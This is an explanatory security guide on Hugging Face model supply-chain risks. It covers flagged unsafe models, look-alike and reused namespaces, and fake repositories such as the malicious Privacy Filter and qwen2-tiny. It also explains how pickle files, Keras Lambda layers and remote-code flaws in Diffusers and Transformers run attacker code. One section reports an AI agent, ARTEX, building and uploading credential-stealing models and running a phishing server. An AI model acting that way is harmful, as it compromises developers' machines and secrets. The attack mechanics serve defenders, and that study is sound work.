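Each organisation has two reasons to care how many others depend on the same component, even though its own risk is 1% in every row. First, the victims of a shared compromise all need help in the same week, and their suppliers may be among them. Second, a component that reaches 1,000 organisations is worth much more effort to an attacker than one that reaches a single company, so its chance of compromise may be higher than 1%.

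The last row also overestimates how many developers are affected. Even when a very popular component is compromised, the attack rarely reaches all of the component's users, because some have an older copy saved and others don't download anything before somebody fixes the problem.

### Unsafe models in public code

Download counts can't show where a model goes after it is downloaded. Nguyen and colleagues, at Adelaide University and the company ElevexAI Systems, tried to trace this in an October 2026 study. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database had flagged as unsafe by January 2026. The flags were for files that can run code when opened, hidden changes to a model's structure that respond to a trigger, and unsafe operations while the model runs.

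The researchers then searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, for each model's exact name and recorded which of the matching projects produced installable packages. They also followed the base_model tags to other models and looked for the names in Spaces.

| Route | Flagged models found there | Where they turned up | The sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories | 449 repositories |
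| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages | Packages from five repositories |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models | 24 models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces | 82 Spaces |

The last column follows a single model, a text sentiment classifier published by the user lxyuan. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and the database flagged it because its pickle file could run code. One of the projects that refer to it, an open-source tool for automating office tasks called activepieces, uses the classifier in its Hugging Face plugin. The project also publishes container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. A company that installs one of these images could depend on the classifier without anyone there having heard of it.

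Only four of the classifier's 24 derivatives had moved to safetensors. Hugging Face hadn't scanned most of the derivatives, but several of those it had scanned triggered warnings about pickle.

A model flagged as unsafe isn't necessarily malicious. The flagged model with the most references, 976 in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. The one with the most derivatives, YOLO11, comes from Ultralytics itself. Many flags mean that a file could run code or contains something often seen in attacks, and ordinary models can trigger them too. The study refers at one point to "confirmed malicious artifacts", which is too strong for the group as a whole. Its limitations section says that a reference doesn't imply actual exploitation.

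The researchers also traced how the names of these models are used in 1,156 Python files, excluding tests. Most often, the name is passed directly to a loading call or stored in a variable first. In some projects, it is passed through a function the developer wrote or used inside an if-statement. None of the recurring patterns included a check on who had published the model or whether the file had changed. The if-statements were used only for practical matters, such as choosing which model to load or checking whether a copy was already on the machine.

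The researchers judged that the flagged problem could take effect in 553 of the loading calls. In 272 of these, the developer had used a convenient function without built-in protection against unsafe pickle files. In another 261, the function had a protective setting that the developer left out or switched off. The figure of 261 may be too high because it includes Transformers calls that don't explicitly ask for safetensors, even though the library prefers that format anyway.

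The study overcounts exposure by including code that may never run, and undercounts it because the GitHub search misses private company code and model names that a program assembles as it runs. Its most useful result is probably how widely one model can spread, since a warning on the classifier's page doesn't carry over to container images that include it or models derived from it.

### Concentration as a defense

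Concentration also helps defenders, because a single hub can scan files, warn users and remove malicious models for everyone. If the same models were spread over 50 small hubs, an attacker could look for the one with the worst scanner, and a defender who found a malicious file would have to persuade 50 operators to delete it.

In the example with 1,000 organisations and one shared component, if good central checks cut the chance of compromise from 1% to 0.1%, the average number of organisations compromised falls from ten to one. To get the same improvement with separate components, all 1,000 organisations would have to do equally good checks themselves, and most wouldn't. A compromise of the shared component would still affect all 1,000, but it would be ten times less likely.

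Shared libraries offer the same advantage. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that common functions such as hf_hub_download should warn the developer, or require approval, before fetching a flagged model. Tools such as pip-audit and Dependabot already alert developers to software packages with known flaws, but Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent for models.

This argument is strong for the hub and the main libraries, which have staff to do the work. It is much weaker for a popular publisher's account, since a repackager with 16% of downloads may have no security staff. Central removal also prevents only future downloads and leaves existing copies in caches, container images and other people's repositories, so a team has to know which models it has.

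### Listing a team's own dependencies

A list of every model a team loads, including the ones it didn't choose directly, is the starting point for measuring its exposure. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Search code, notebooks, configuration files and container build files for loading calls such as from_pretrained, pipeline, hf_hub_download, snapshot_download and YOLO. The model's name is often in a variable or a separate settings file, so search for known model names and namespaces as well.
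2. Look in the model caches on laptops, test servers and production machines. This finds models whose names never appear in the team's own code. If the company logs its network traffic, requests to Hugging Face will reveal others.
3. Check installed packages and container images for models that come with them or that they download on first use.
4. For each model, record the hub, the full address, the commit hash, the file format, the loading library and its version, whether the code permits remote code, and who in the team is responsible for it.
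5. Follow the base_model tags to the parent, then to the parent's parent, until there are no more. A model made by merging others has several parents. Note whether each descendant has its own copy of the weights or fetches the base model when it loads.

Datasets deserve the same treatment if the team downloads those too.

The list is most useful when the team counts how many of its systems share an entry at each level. Here is an invented team with four systems, all of which get their models from Hugging Face:

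| System | Publisher of the files | Base model | Loading library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email sorter | The team itself | Google's BERT | Transformers |
| Support chatbot | A repackager | Qwen | llama.cpp |
| Contract summariser | An individual user (adapter) | Qwen | Transformers |
| Photo tagger | Ultralytics | YOLO11 | Ultralytics |

The team looks well spread out by publisher, with an index of 0.25, the lowest possible for four systems with one publisher each. The index by base model is 0.375, because two of the four systems descend from Qwen. The index by hub is 1, because all four come from the same hub. The summariser also needs closer examination, since either the adapter's publisher or Alibaba could change what it loads.

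Parentage is the least reliable part of the list. Publishers fill in the base_model tags themselves and can omit them, get them wrong or falsify them. When a model has no tag, its configuration and model card may identify the parent. If they don't, "unknown" is a more useful entry than a blank. Some organisations keep all this information as an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's models, data and software, which is easy to search when a compromise is reported. Nguyen and colleagues consider such lists still immature for recording security information, so an up-to-date spreadsheet may serve a small team just as well.

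## Checking that a model name leads to the right publisher

Each entry in a team's list of models includes an address, and someone has to check that the address belongs to the publisher the team intended. Mistakes are easy to make on Hugging Face, where an attacker can imitate a well-known name, copy the real model's card, offer a repackaged version of a popular model, claim a name before the real release, or register a name that its owner has abandoned.

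### Look-alike names

On a package registry, a name one letter away from a famous one, such as "djago" for "django", is a warning sign because there is no good reason to choose it. But *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, found that small changes to a model's name are part of the normal convention. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for example, are real Qwen models of different sizes whose names differ by one character. A tool that flags every near-miss would therefore flag many legitimate models. If it is adjusted to ignore ordinary differences in size and version, it will miss a fake with a plausible size that the real publisher never released.

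In 2025, researchers from Beijing University of Technology and Huazhong University of Science and Technology published a large count of look-alike names on Hugging Face. They compared about a million models with the 100 most downloaded, and datasets with the 100 top trending. They also examined organisation names.

| | Number examined | Look-alikes | What the researchers found among the look-alikes |
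|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% had suspicious and harmful characteristics |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% showed signs of intentional impersonation, judging from a sample |
| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent |

The researchers call all 1,574 models "potentially malicious", but they make up only about one model in 650, and only about 160 of them looked suspicious. Many of the rest may be legitimate models with similar names, as expected under the naming convention. Comparing the three percentages makes little sense because each measures something different.

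The count probably also misses many imitations, because a fake version of a new or moderately popular model may not resemble anything in the top 100.

### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, at openai/privacy-filter. Soon afterwards somebody published Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which used the same model name under a plausible-sounding namespace. Because "open-oss" is four single-character changes away from "openai", a search for spelling mistakes could easily have missed it.

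HiddenLayer, a company that sells security tools for AI, found malicious code in the repository on May 7. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes the attack in stages:

1. The developer opens a model card that the attackers copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, including the link to OpenAI's own documentation. It differs in one place, where it tells users to download the repository and run a script by hand: start.bat on Windows, or loader.py on Linux and macOS.
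2. The Python script creates a dummy model and prints fake training output, so that it looks like an ordinary loader. It then calls a function with a name that suggests a check on the files' integrity. In fact, this function fetches a command from a public text-sharing site and runs it in a hidden window.
3. The command downloads another script, which asks Windows for administrator rights, tells Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore the malware, and launches it.
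4. The malware takes screenshots and steals browser passwords, login cookies, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets.

Because the command was on a separate site, the attackers could change the payload without editing the repository. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without an error message.

Users had to run the script to be infected; downloading the files wasn't enough. According to The Hacker News (2026), the instructions presented the script as the way to install the software the model needed and start the model. This may not have seemed strange, since many honest projects come with a similar setup script.

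The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and its evidence on the likes is good. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had usernames consisting of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. It is hard to believe that 657 of 667 real people would follow the same two patterns, even though many people put digits after their names.

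The evidence on the downloads is less direct, because HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of who downloaded the files. But automated requests count as downloads, so a simple script can produce a large total, and attackers who fake likes have little reason not to fake downloads too. The 244,000 figure is therefore not a usable estimate of the number of victims.

Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. One server used in the attack had also distributed malware that HiddenLayer links to a malicious npm package, so the same people may be attacking several open-source registries.

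### Repackaged models and names claimed early

Some of the accounts that liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed an account called anthfu. On April 24, anthfu had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same malicious script, which fetched its commands from the same place. Anthfu presented the repositories as versions of other popular models, with names like Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF.

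That name follows the convention. It describes a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, that somebody has trained on the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude and saved in the GGUF format. Hobbyists publish real models with similar names. The name describes the supposed contents, and only the namespace shows who published them.

A developer can't simply avoid unfamiliar namespaces, because honest repackagers are among the hub's most popular publishers.

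Some software makes the confusion worse by discarding the namespace after the download. *fix: preserve HF namespace in pulled user model names* (fl0rianr, 2026) describes a program for running models that used only the part after the slash as the local name. LiquidAI/LFM2.5-8B-A1B-GGUF and a version from the repackager unsloth therefore ended up with the same name on the user's machine. A developer could check the publisher on the hub and still lose track of whose files were running.

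An attacker can also use a model name before its obvious owner does. In *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner*, Peles, a researcher at the security company JFrog, describes a repository called dtonala/DeepSeek-R2 that delivered a cryptocurrency miner. DeepSeek-R1 was very popular, and Peles describes its successor as still in beta, so someone eager to try R2 might have found nothing official to compare the fake with.

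One clue that the model was fake was its PyTorch format, since DeepSeek's official models use safetensors. A different format doesn't prove a model is fake, but it is a good reason to check. Attackers can also claim a namespace before the real organisation does, as 5stars217 did with organisation confusion.

### The fake Qwen2 test models

In October 2026, Pluto Security uncovered a campaign in which an attacker passed off malicious repositories as tiny test versions of Qwen2. The attacker had published 31 of them through seven Hugging Face accounts since September, according to Antipov (2026) in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, an article for the Russian news site SecurityLab. Pluto's researchers found the first wave through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account.

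The attacker targeted people who used Xinference or GPUStack to serve models on GPU servers. If the user had allowed remote code, the attacker's Python ran before any model loaded. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed other miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the machine.

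Tiny test models make good bait for attackers. People load them to see whether a server works and don't much care how good the answers are, so they probably spend less time checking who published them.

Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. By October 28, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 of the whole campaign's just over 32,000 downloads. When Antipov's article came out, Hugging Face had blocked that repository, but a copy from another account was still available.

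Pluto warns against counting downloads as infections, and the attacker's income supports this. The main wallet had received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download in the campaign, so most downloads probably didn't result in long-running mining. In one case, nine machines, apparently in one cluster, began mining at the same moment and stopped about six minutes later, and an administrator may have noticed them.

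Reading the namespace would have been enough to avoid this attack. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models under Qwen, and MENXIANGYU belongs to a different publisher.

### Abandoned names

An address can also become dangerous after a team has checked it. When a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this problem Model Namespace Reuse.

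Unit 42 uses an invented company, DentalAI, to show how an attacker can take over a model name. DentalAI's model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images, and other people's programs load it as DentalAI/toothfAIry. If DentalAI deletes its account, those programs get a "not found" error. An attacker can then register the name DentalAI and upload a malicious model called toothfAIry. The programs start working again, but they now load the attacker's files.

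In that case somebody may notice that the model was missing for a while. A transfer of ownership is more dangerous because nothing visibly breaks:

1. Another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI and moves the model to Dentalligence/toothfAIry.
2. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one. Everyone's code keeps working, so nobody has a reason to change it.
3. The administrators delete the DentalAI account, which they no longer need.
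4. An attacker registers the name DentalAI and uploads a model called toothfAIry.
5. The old address now leads to an actual repository again, so the redirect stops. Any program that still asks for DentalAI/toothfAIry gets the attacker's version.

As SC Media points out, the lack of downtime may make the switch less likely to arouse suspicion.

Re-registered publisher names also affect people who never use Hugging Face directly, because cloud companies list its models in their own catalogues. Unit 42 checked the Hugging Face models offered in Google's Vertex AI and found several whose publisher accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the account names and uploaded a model with a payload that connected back to their own servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the container running it, which had limited access to the rest of Google's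 cloud.

The same method worked in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint that served the model. This gave them initial access to the user's Azure environment. They removed the payload after each demonstration. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, also listed several models with reusable names.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents users from deploying them. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describes no specific fix by either company and warns that the risk remains.

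Even a daily scan could miss a takeover if it checks only for missing authors. If an attacker registers a name within hours of its deletion, the author exists again by the next scan.

Outside the catalogues, Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub, some of them well known, that refer to models with reusable names. It also found such names in model cards, documentation, example notebooks and the default settings of programs. Unit 42 reports no criminal use of the method, but it would be unwise to rely on that, because an attacker needs only a free account and a search through public code.

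### A procedure for checking a publisher

Most of these tricks fail if somebody spends a few minutes on the publisher before the team first loads a model:

1. Start from the publisher's own website, at an address that someone on the team already knows, and follow its link to the hub.
2. Compare the whole address, including the namespace, with the one in the team's code.
3. See whether the organisation has Hugging Face's verified mark.
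4. Look through the account's other repositories and when they appeared.
5. Ignore the trending list, and give downloads and likes little weight.
6. Record the full address in the team's list of models. Every so often, test all the addresses on the list for redirects and missing owners.

The most useful step is to start from the publisher's site. OpenAI's site wouldn't have linked to Open-OSS, nor Alibaba's to MENXIANGYU. But a search engine is a poor way to find the site. Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes fake GitHub projects that appeared among the top results on Google. Check Point, the security company that discovered them, thinks the attackers tuned the titles, descriptions and web addresses to rank well. Each download contained a program that OpenAI or Anthropic really had signed, along with a malicious library that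 the program loaded, so a user who checked the program's signature would have found it valid.

The publisher's site is less helpful for repackaged models, because it may link only to the original. A team can convert the original itself, or treat the repackager as a separate publisher and check that account too. Many individuals who publish models have no website. An old page on a real publisher's site may still link to an abandoned address.

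### What the verified mark proves

In *Organization Verification*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, an employee explained that staff verify organisations by hand and that the verification mark means an organisation is who it claims to be. A user in the thread complained that strangers had registered their organisation's name and were using its logo. A familiar name and logo without the mark are therefore very weak evidence of who the publisher is.

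A missing verification mark is weak evidence that an organisation is fake. In *Request Organization Verification for "Qwen" (Official Alibaba Tongyi Lab LLM Series)*, myazid asked Hugging Face to verify the real Qwen account, which already hosted one of the most widely used families of language models. A developer who rejected every unverified organisation at that time would have rejected Qwen. Only organisations can get the mark, so it can't help with models from individuals.

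*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) lists organisation verification among Hugging Face's defenses against malicious models, along with user permissions, commit hashes and model cards. Of these, model cards offer the least protection against a fake, since the Privacy Filter attackers copied OpenAI's. Comparing the two cards can still help a developer spot the fake, as the only instructions that differed in that case were the dangerous ones.

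A mark tells a team who runs the account, which is a separate matter from whether the files are safe.

### Account history and popularity

An account's activity is more informative than its age. In early December 2026, TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reported on another campaign that JFrog had discovered. The attackers used 175 Hugging Face accounts to host 3,501 Spaces that led visitors to password-stealing malware. They created all the pages on a single day, but they had registered most of the accounts the year before, so a rule against new accounts would have let those through.

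A burst of uploads is a better warning sign. The anthfu account uploaded its six repositories, supposedly versions of several unrelated models, on the same day. An honest repackager might do the same after writing a conversion script, so a burst is a reason to investigate, not proof of malice.

History is most useful for detecting that someone has taken over an abandoned name. If people were using a model in March and the oldest repository in its namespace dates from October, the name may have a new owner. But an honest duplicate can look new because it doesn't keep the original's history, and Git lets people choose the dates on their commits, so a dishonest copy can look old. A real release also has no history on its first day, when a fake version is most likely to attract people.

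Popularity deserves less weight than any of this, because attackers can manufacture it. In the game-cheat campaign, the attackers' GitHub accounts gave each other about 340,000 stars, roughly 200 per repository. A fake model also doesn't need many downloads to look established. qwen2-tiny had 28,412, which made it seem more popular than the great majority of legitimate models.

A repository can be malicious even if its star count isn't inflated. Check Point saw no sign of fake stars on the Yoba repositories, which got their visitors from Google instead, so a team looking only for inflated numbers would have missed them.

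Steady use over several years is harder to fake than a sudden spike, so it may help identify the original repository when two publishers both claim to have it. It doesn't show that the same person still controls the account.

### Rechecking old addresses

A team should recheck its list of models from time to time, because a publisher may delete its account after the team adopts its model. A "not found" response (code 404) means the model is gone or no longer public, and the team should remove the address from its code before anyone else can claim it. A redirect (code 307) means the model has moved. The team should confirm the new owner and then switch to the new address, even though the old one still works. This is urgent if the old owner's account no longer exists.

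The test works only if the team runs it before an attacker registers the name again and uploads a model. After that, the address responds normally. Pinning the model to a commit hash helps, because the attacker can't put different files behind the old hash.

All of these checks only confirm the publisher's identity, so they can't catch a trusted-source takeover. An attacker who gets into the real publisher's account can upload a malicious model at the right address, with the verified mark, years of history and millions of genuine downloads. A team has to inspect the files themselves to catch this.

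## Finding out what code runs when a model is loaded

A model's weights are only numbers, so a computer needs code to load and use them. That code may come from a library the developer has already installed, from the weights file itself, or from other files in the repository. A team should find out where the code comes from before it loads an unfamiliar model, because anyone who supplies the code can run it on the team's machine.

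*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) compares 13 ways of saving a model in five popular frameworks: Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost. Some produce a self-contained file, which holds everything needed to rebuild the model in one call. Others save only the weights, so the developer has to get the model's structure from somewhere else. Self-contained files are more convenient, but they have to describe the model's logic, which gives an attacker room to add code. Six of the 13 options can run arbitrary code by design, and every framework has at least one of them. The paper rates the other seven as only partly designed for security.

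### Pickle files

A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows, in sequence, to rebuild Python objects. Some instructions supply a number or a piece of text. Others name a function, import the module that contains it, and call it.

To load a typical PyTorch weights file, Python has to call a function named in the file once for every tensor (a grid of numbers) in the model. This is normally a PyTorch function that builds the tensor from raw data. A malicious file names a different function, such as one that runs system commands, and Python calls that too because plain pickle has no list of permitted functions. Attackers usually add the call through `__reduce__`, a method that lets any Python object specify how to rebuild it.

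A payload in a pickle file runs while Python is loading the file, so testing the model afterwards is too late to stop it. The rest of the file can hold genuine weights, in which case the model works normally. A developer can inspect the file first with Python's pickletools module, which lists a pickle's instructions without running them.

File extensions are a poor guide to whether a model file contains a pickle. PyTorch files ending in .pt, .pth or .bin usually do, as do files that scikit-learn users save with joblib.

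PyTorch's main protection is the weights_only setting, which has been on by default since version 2.6. It makes PyTorch read the pickle with a restricted reader that accepts tensors and simple values and blocks any other imports. Some older files don't load this way, and a developer who gets an error may switch the setting off, which removes the protection.

The other frameworks have their own alternatives to pickle:

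- For scikit-learn, Hugging Face's Skops format lists any types in the file that it doesn't already trust, and loads the model only after the user approves them. This works only if the user understands the list.
- ONNX, a format that many frameworks share, reduces a model to a graph of permitted mathematical operations. Many scikit-learn models can't be converted to it.
- XGBoost models all have the same basic structure, so a JSON file is enough to describe one. But it omits some of the settings needed for further training, and XGBoost's developers recommend pickle for people who want to keep those.

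A library may also open an unsafe file on the developer's behalf. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Diffusers CogView4 Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) describes such a flaw in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio generators. Opening a malicious checkpoint (a file of saved weights) could run the attacker's code.

### Lambda layers in Keras

Keras builds neural networks out of layers, most of which come with the library. A Lambda layer lets the developer insert their own Python expression, for example to divide every pixel value by 255. When the developer saves the model, Keras can store that expression in the file as bytecode, the compiled form of Python. The bytecode runs when someone loads the model without protection.

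This is easy to overlook because the current .keras format looks like plain data. It is a ZIP archive whose main file, config.json, describes the model's layers, and that description can include the bytecode.

The Keras safe_mode setting, on by default, blocks Lambda code from loading. It applies only to the .keras format, but models in the older .h5 format can contain code too.

Digregorio and colleagues also tested whether such protections work. They examined tools that save complete models and advertise security features, and found six previously unknown flaws that each let a malicious model run arbitrary code. The six include the first officially recognised flaws in Keras's safe mode. Very few flaws had been recorded in these tools before, probably because few people had looked for them.

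The researchers then surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that terms like "safe mode" made them more confident that loading a model was secure. Safe mode is still worth leaving on because it blocks the simplest attack, but it isn't enough reason to load a stranger's model.

### TensorFlow operations

TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a graph of operations, which TensorFlow runs when someone uses the model. The format doesn't need to store Python code. Most of the operations do arithmetic, but others read or write files or use the network, often for ordinary reasons such as loading data. TensorFlow's security documentation therefore tells users to treat models as programs.

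In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025) used an AI agent to search TensorFlow's source code for functions that remain in a saved model and can read or write files or communicate over a network, even though their official purpose is something else, such as printing or debugging. Nabeel and Starov checked a sample of the results by hand.

The researchers used these functions in two demonstration models. One sent a secret file to an outside server, and the other downloaded malware and wrote it to disk. The second model could not start the malware directly, so it relied on the computer running the file later. Both attacks were designed to begin when someone asked the model for a prediction, so a developer who only checked that the model loaded would not have seen them.

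Nabeel and Starov describe SavedModel as inherently more secure than pickle, but Digregorio and colleagues put the two in the same category because both allow code execution by design. A pickle gives an attacker more freedom because it can call any Python function directly. But a SavedModel can still read a password file and send it to an attacker, so defenders should also treat a SavedModel from a stranger as an untrusted program.

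### Python files in the repository

In Transformers, remote code usually runs through the configuration file:

1. The developer calls from_pretrained with trust_remote_code=True.
2. The library downloads config.json. An entry called auto_map tells it which Python files define the model and its configuration.
3. The library downloads those files and imports them. Python runs a file's main body as soon as something imports it.
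4. The library builds the model from the imported code, and only then loads the weights.

A payload in one of the Python files can therefore run before the library reads any weights. It has the same access to the machine as the developer's own programs.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* why publishers need remote code. A configuration file can describe a network made of standard parts, but a new way of processing text may need new code. Without remote code, every user would have to rebuild the design by hand. The paper's examples include DeepSeek-R1, whose repository came with its own Python configuration file.

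PyTorch Hub, a separate system for sharing models, depends on remote code even more. Its models are in ordinary GitHub repositories, each with a script called hubconf.py that fetches and builds the model. To load the model, PyTorch has to run that script.

Siddiq and colleagues warn of planted copies, account takeovers, and tampering on the way to the user, including in the local cache. A changed file in the cache can run every time someone loads the model, even if the repository on the hub is clean. Teams that share a cache folder should limit who can write to it.

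### Credential-stealing models from an AI agent

On November 24, 2026, an account on Hugging Face published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, whose files contained a program that stole credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog investigated and concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the program. The agent, ARTEX, is designed for offensive security work and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

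The model's auto_map entry pointed to the attacker's Python files, so the payload ran for anyone who allowed remote code. The repository also contained two malicious pickle files with the same payload and a chat template that tried to run code. PyTorch 2.6 and later would have blocked the pickle files by default.

The payload collected environment variables and any access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. It then uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, using a write token stored in the malicious code. A company that lets its servers send anything to Hugging Face would probably not have noticed the upload. ThreatRoundup recommends letting these servers download from the hub but not upload.

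The payload ran on the agent's own machine during a test, fourteen seconds after the upload. It leaked the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list, which showed that the agent was also running a phishing server.

The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a tokenizer loader would respond. Five hours after the first model, the uploader published another, mistral-7b-utterance, under a new account name. It had no weights and relied entirely on remote code, but Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The payload looked for model folders and database settings that seem to have belonged to one particular model-serving system.

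Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day: the two models, the nine tests and two repositories for receiving stolen data. JFrog found no data from a real victim. Someone may still have loaded the models, since a firewall could have blocked the upload, but the models were available for less than a day.

The first model could have compromised developers who loaded pickle files with old settings. The second was harmless to anyone who kept remote code disabled, provided the loading library applied that setting.

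### The Diffusers flaws

Diffusers also has a trust_remote_code setting. If a repository contains its own pipeline (code that connects the parts of an image generator), the library is supposed to stop unless the developer has given permission. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), published on July 27, describes three flaws that let code run anyway. The Hacker News reported more than 8.1 million downloads of Diffusers that month.

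The library checked for permission in the function that downloaded a repository's files. A different part of the library then read the configuration again, determined what code the model needed, and loaded that code. If this step found code that the check had missed, the code ran even though the developer had refused permission.

- CVE-2026-44827 worked with the default settings. When a developer doesn't request a custom pipeline, the library stores Python's empty value, None. The loading step turned this into a filename and looked for None.py, but the permission check didn't. A repository with a file of that name could run code and still produce a working image generator. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-41* (2026), the victim only had to make an ordinary loading call.
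- CVE-2026-45804 was a race. The library downloaded the configuration and checked it, then requested the rest of the repository separately. If the attacker changed the repository between the two requests, the library loaded code that it hadn't checked.
- CVE-2026-44513 covered three related cases. In one, the developer took the model from one repository and the pipeline from another, and the library checked only the first repository's list of files. In the other two, the developer loaded the model from a local folder. The library then skipped the download function, and the permission check with it.

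Copying a model to internal storage before loading it is normally a good habit, but in the local-folder cases it bypassed the permission check.

The race was harder to exploit. In Zaban and Shani's tests, the attacker had about 0.3 seconds to make the change. Suppose a repository gets 10,000 fresh downloads a day, spread evenly. The expected number of downloads in that gap at any moment is:

10,000 × 0.3 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 0.035

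On average, the attacker would need about 29 brief changes to catch one person. They would also need control of a popular repository, so this flaw was mainly useful after a takeover. The flaw didn't affect a developer who already had all the files in the local cache.

Zaban and Shani describe all the flaws as gaps between the time of the check and the time of use. Strictly, only the race depended on timing, and its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2026-45804 Detail* (2026), classifies it as this type of flaw. The others could be exploited even if the repository stayed the same throughout, because the check and the loading step looked for different things or the check never ran.

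Hugging Face fixed the flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0, released around May 1, almost three months before the July analysis. The new version checks for permission in the function that loads outside code, whether that code comes from the hub or a local folder. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), the project's advisory for CVE-2026-44513, suggests that people who can't upgrade inspect local copies for unexpected Python files, but warns that upgrading is the only complete fix.

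### The Transformers flaws

Transformers had a similar problem. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported on June 4 that Pluto Security had disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that ran an attacker's code even when the developer had left remote code off. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces it to three weaknesses:

1. The library copied nearly every field in a model's config.json into its own settings, including internal fields that a publisher should never control.
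2. One of these internal fields, _attn_implementation_internal, selected the code for attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another. The library filtered the public version of this field but not the internal one.
3. If the field contained something that looked like a Hugging Face address, the library treated it as the location of a kernel, a package of fast code for graphics processors. It downloaded the package and imported it without asking.

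An attacker could therefore publish a normal-looking model with no Python files and keep the malicious code in a second repository. Anyone reading the model's own files would have seen only one odd field in the configuration.

Pluto Security says the flaw affects Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines with the optional kernels package installed. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42943 · Hugging Face · Huggingface/Transformers* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's narrower range is probably right because the company identifies the release that introduced the vulnerable code. Both companies agree that 5.3.0 fixed the flaw.

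People downloaded the vulnerable versions about 232 million times between late August 2025 and early March 2026. That number greatly overstates the exposure, because people downloaded the required kernels package only about 1.7 million times in the same period. Pluto Security argues that this requirement concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, since powerful GPU servers are the most likely to have the package, but it probably did both. As with models, download counts are only a rough guide to the number of machines.

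The slow uptake of the fix is more worrying. Hugging Face released it in version 5.3.0 on March 4, but nearly three months later vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations. Pluto Security blames release notes that gave the fix little prominence. Automated builds that request an old version probably contributed too.

Another Transformers flaw became public on June 3. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a problem in Transformers 5.2.0 with LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. A malicious repository's configuration could override the developer's refusal to run remote code.

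Zaban and Shani found a related weakness that affects people who do allow remote code. If the publisher changed the repository between the two steps, Transformers sometimes checked the configuration at one commit but downloaded the Python files from a newer one. The library printed a warning and ran the code anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem.

Leaving trust_remote_code off is still the right default because it stops the simplest attacks. But the setting works only if every part of the library applies it, so a team also needs to keep its loading libraries up to date.

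### What safetensors prevents

A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The numbers follow the header. A program can read them into memory without calling any function named in the file, which removes the pickle attack.

Safetensors doesn't protect the rest of the repository. A model with safetensors weights can still have an auto_map entry that points to malicious Python, and the Diffusers and Transformers flaws didn't depend on the weight format either. In *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, 黃 reports Spectrum Security's warning that attackers can also tamper with the separate files that control a safetensors model's conversations. GGUF stores the chat template, which contains the instructions for conversations, in the same file as the weights. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026)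 describes attackers using a GGUF chat template to make a model print a malicious command.

Using safetensors also does not reveal what the weights do. A weight backdoor is made of ordinary numbers, so the format stores it like any other weights.

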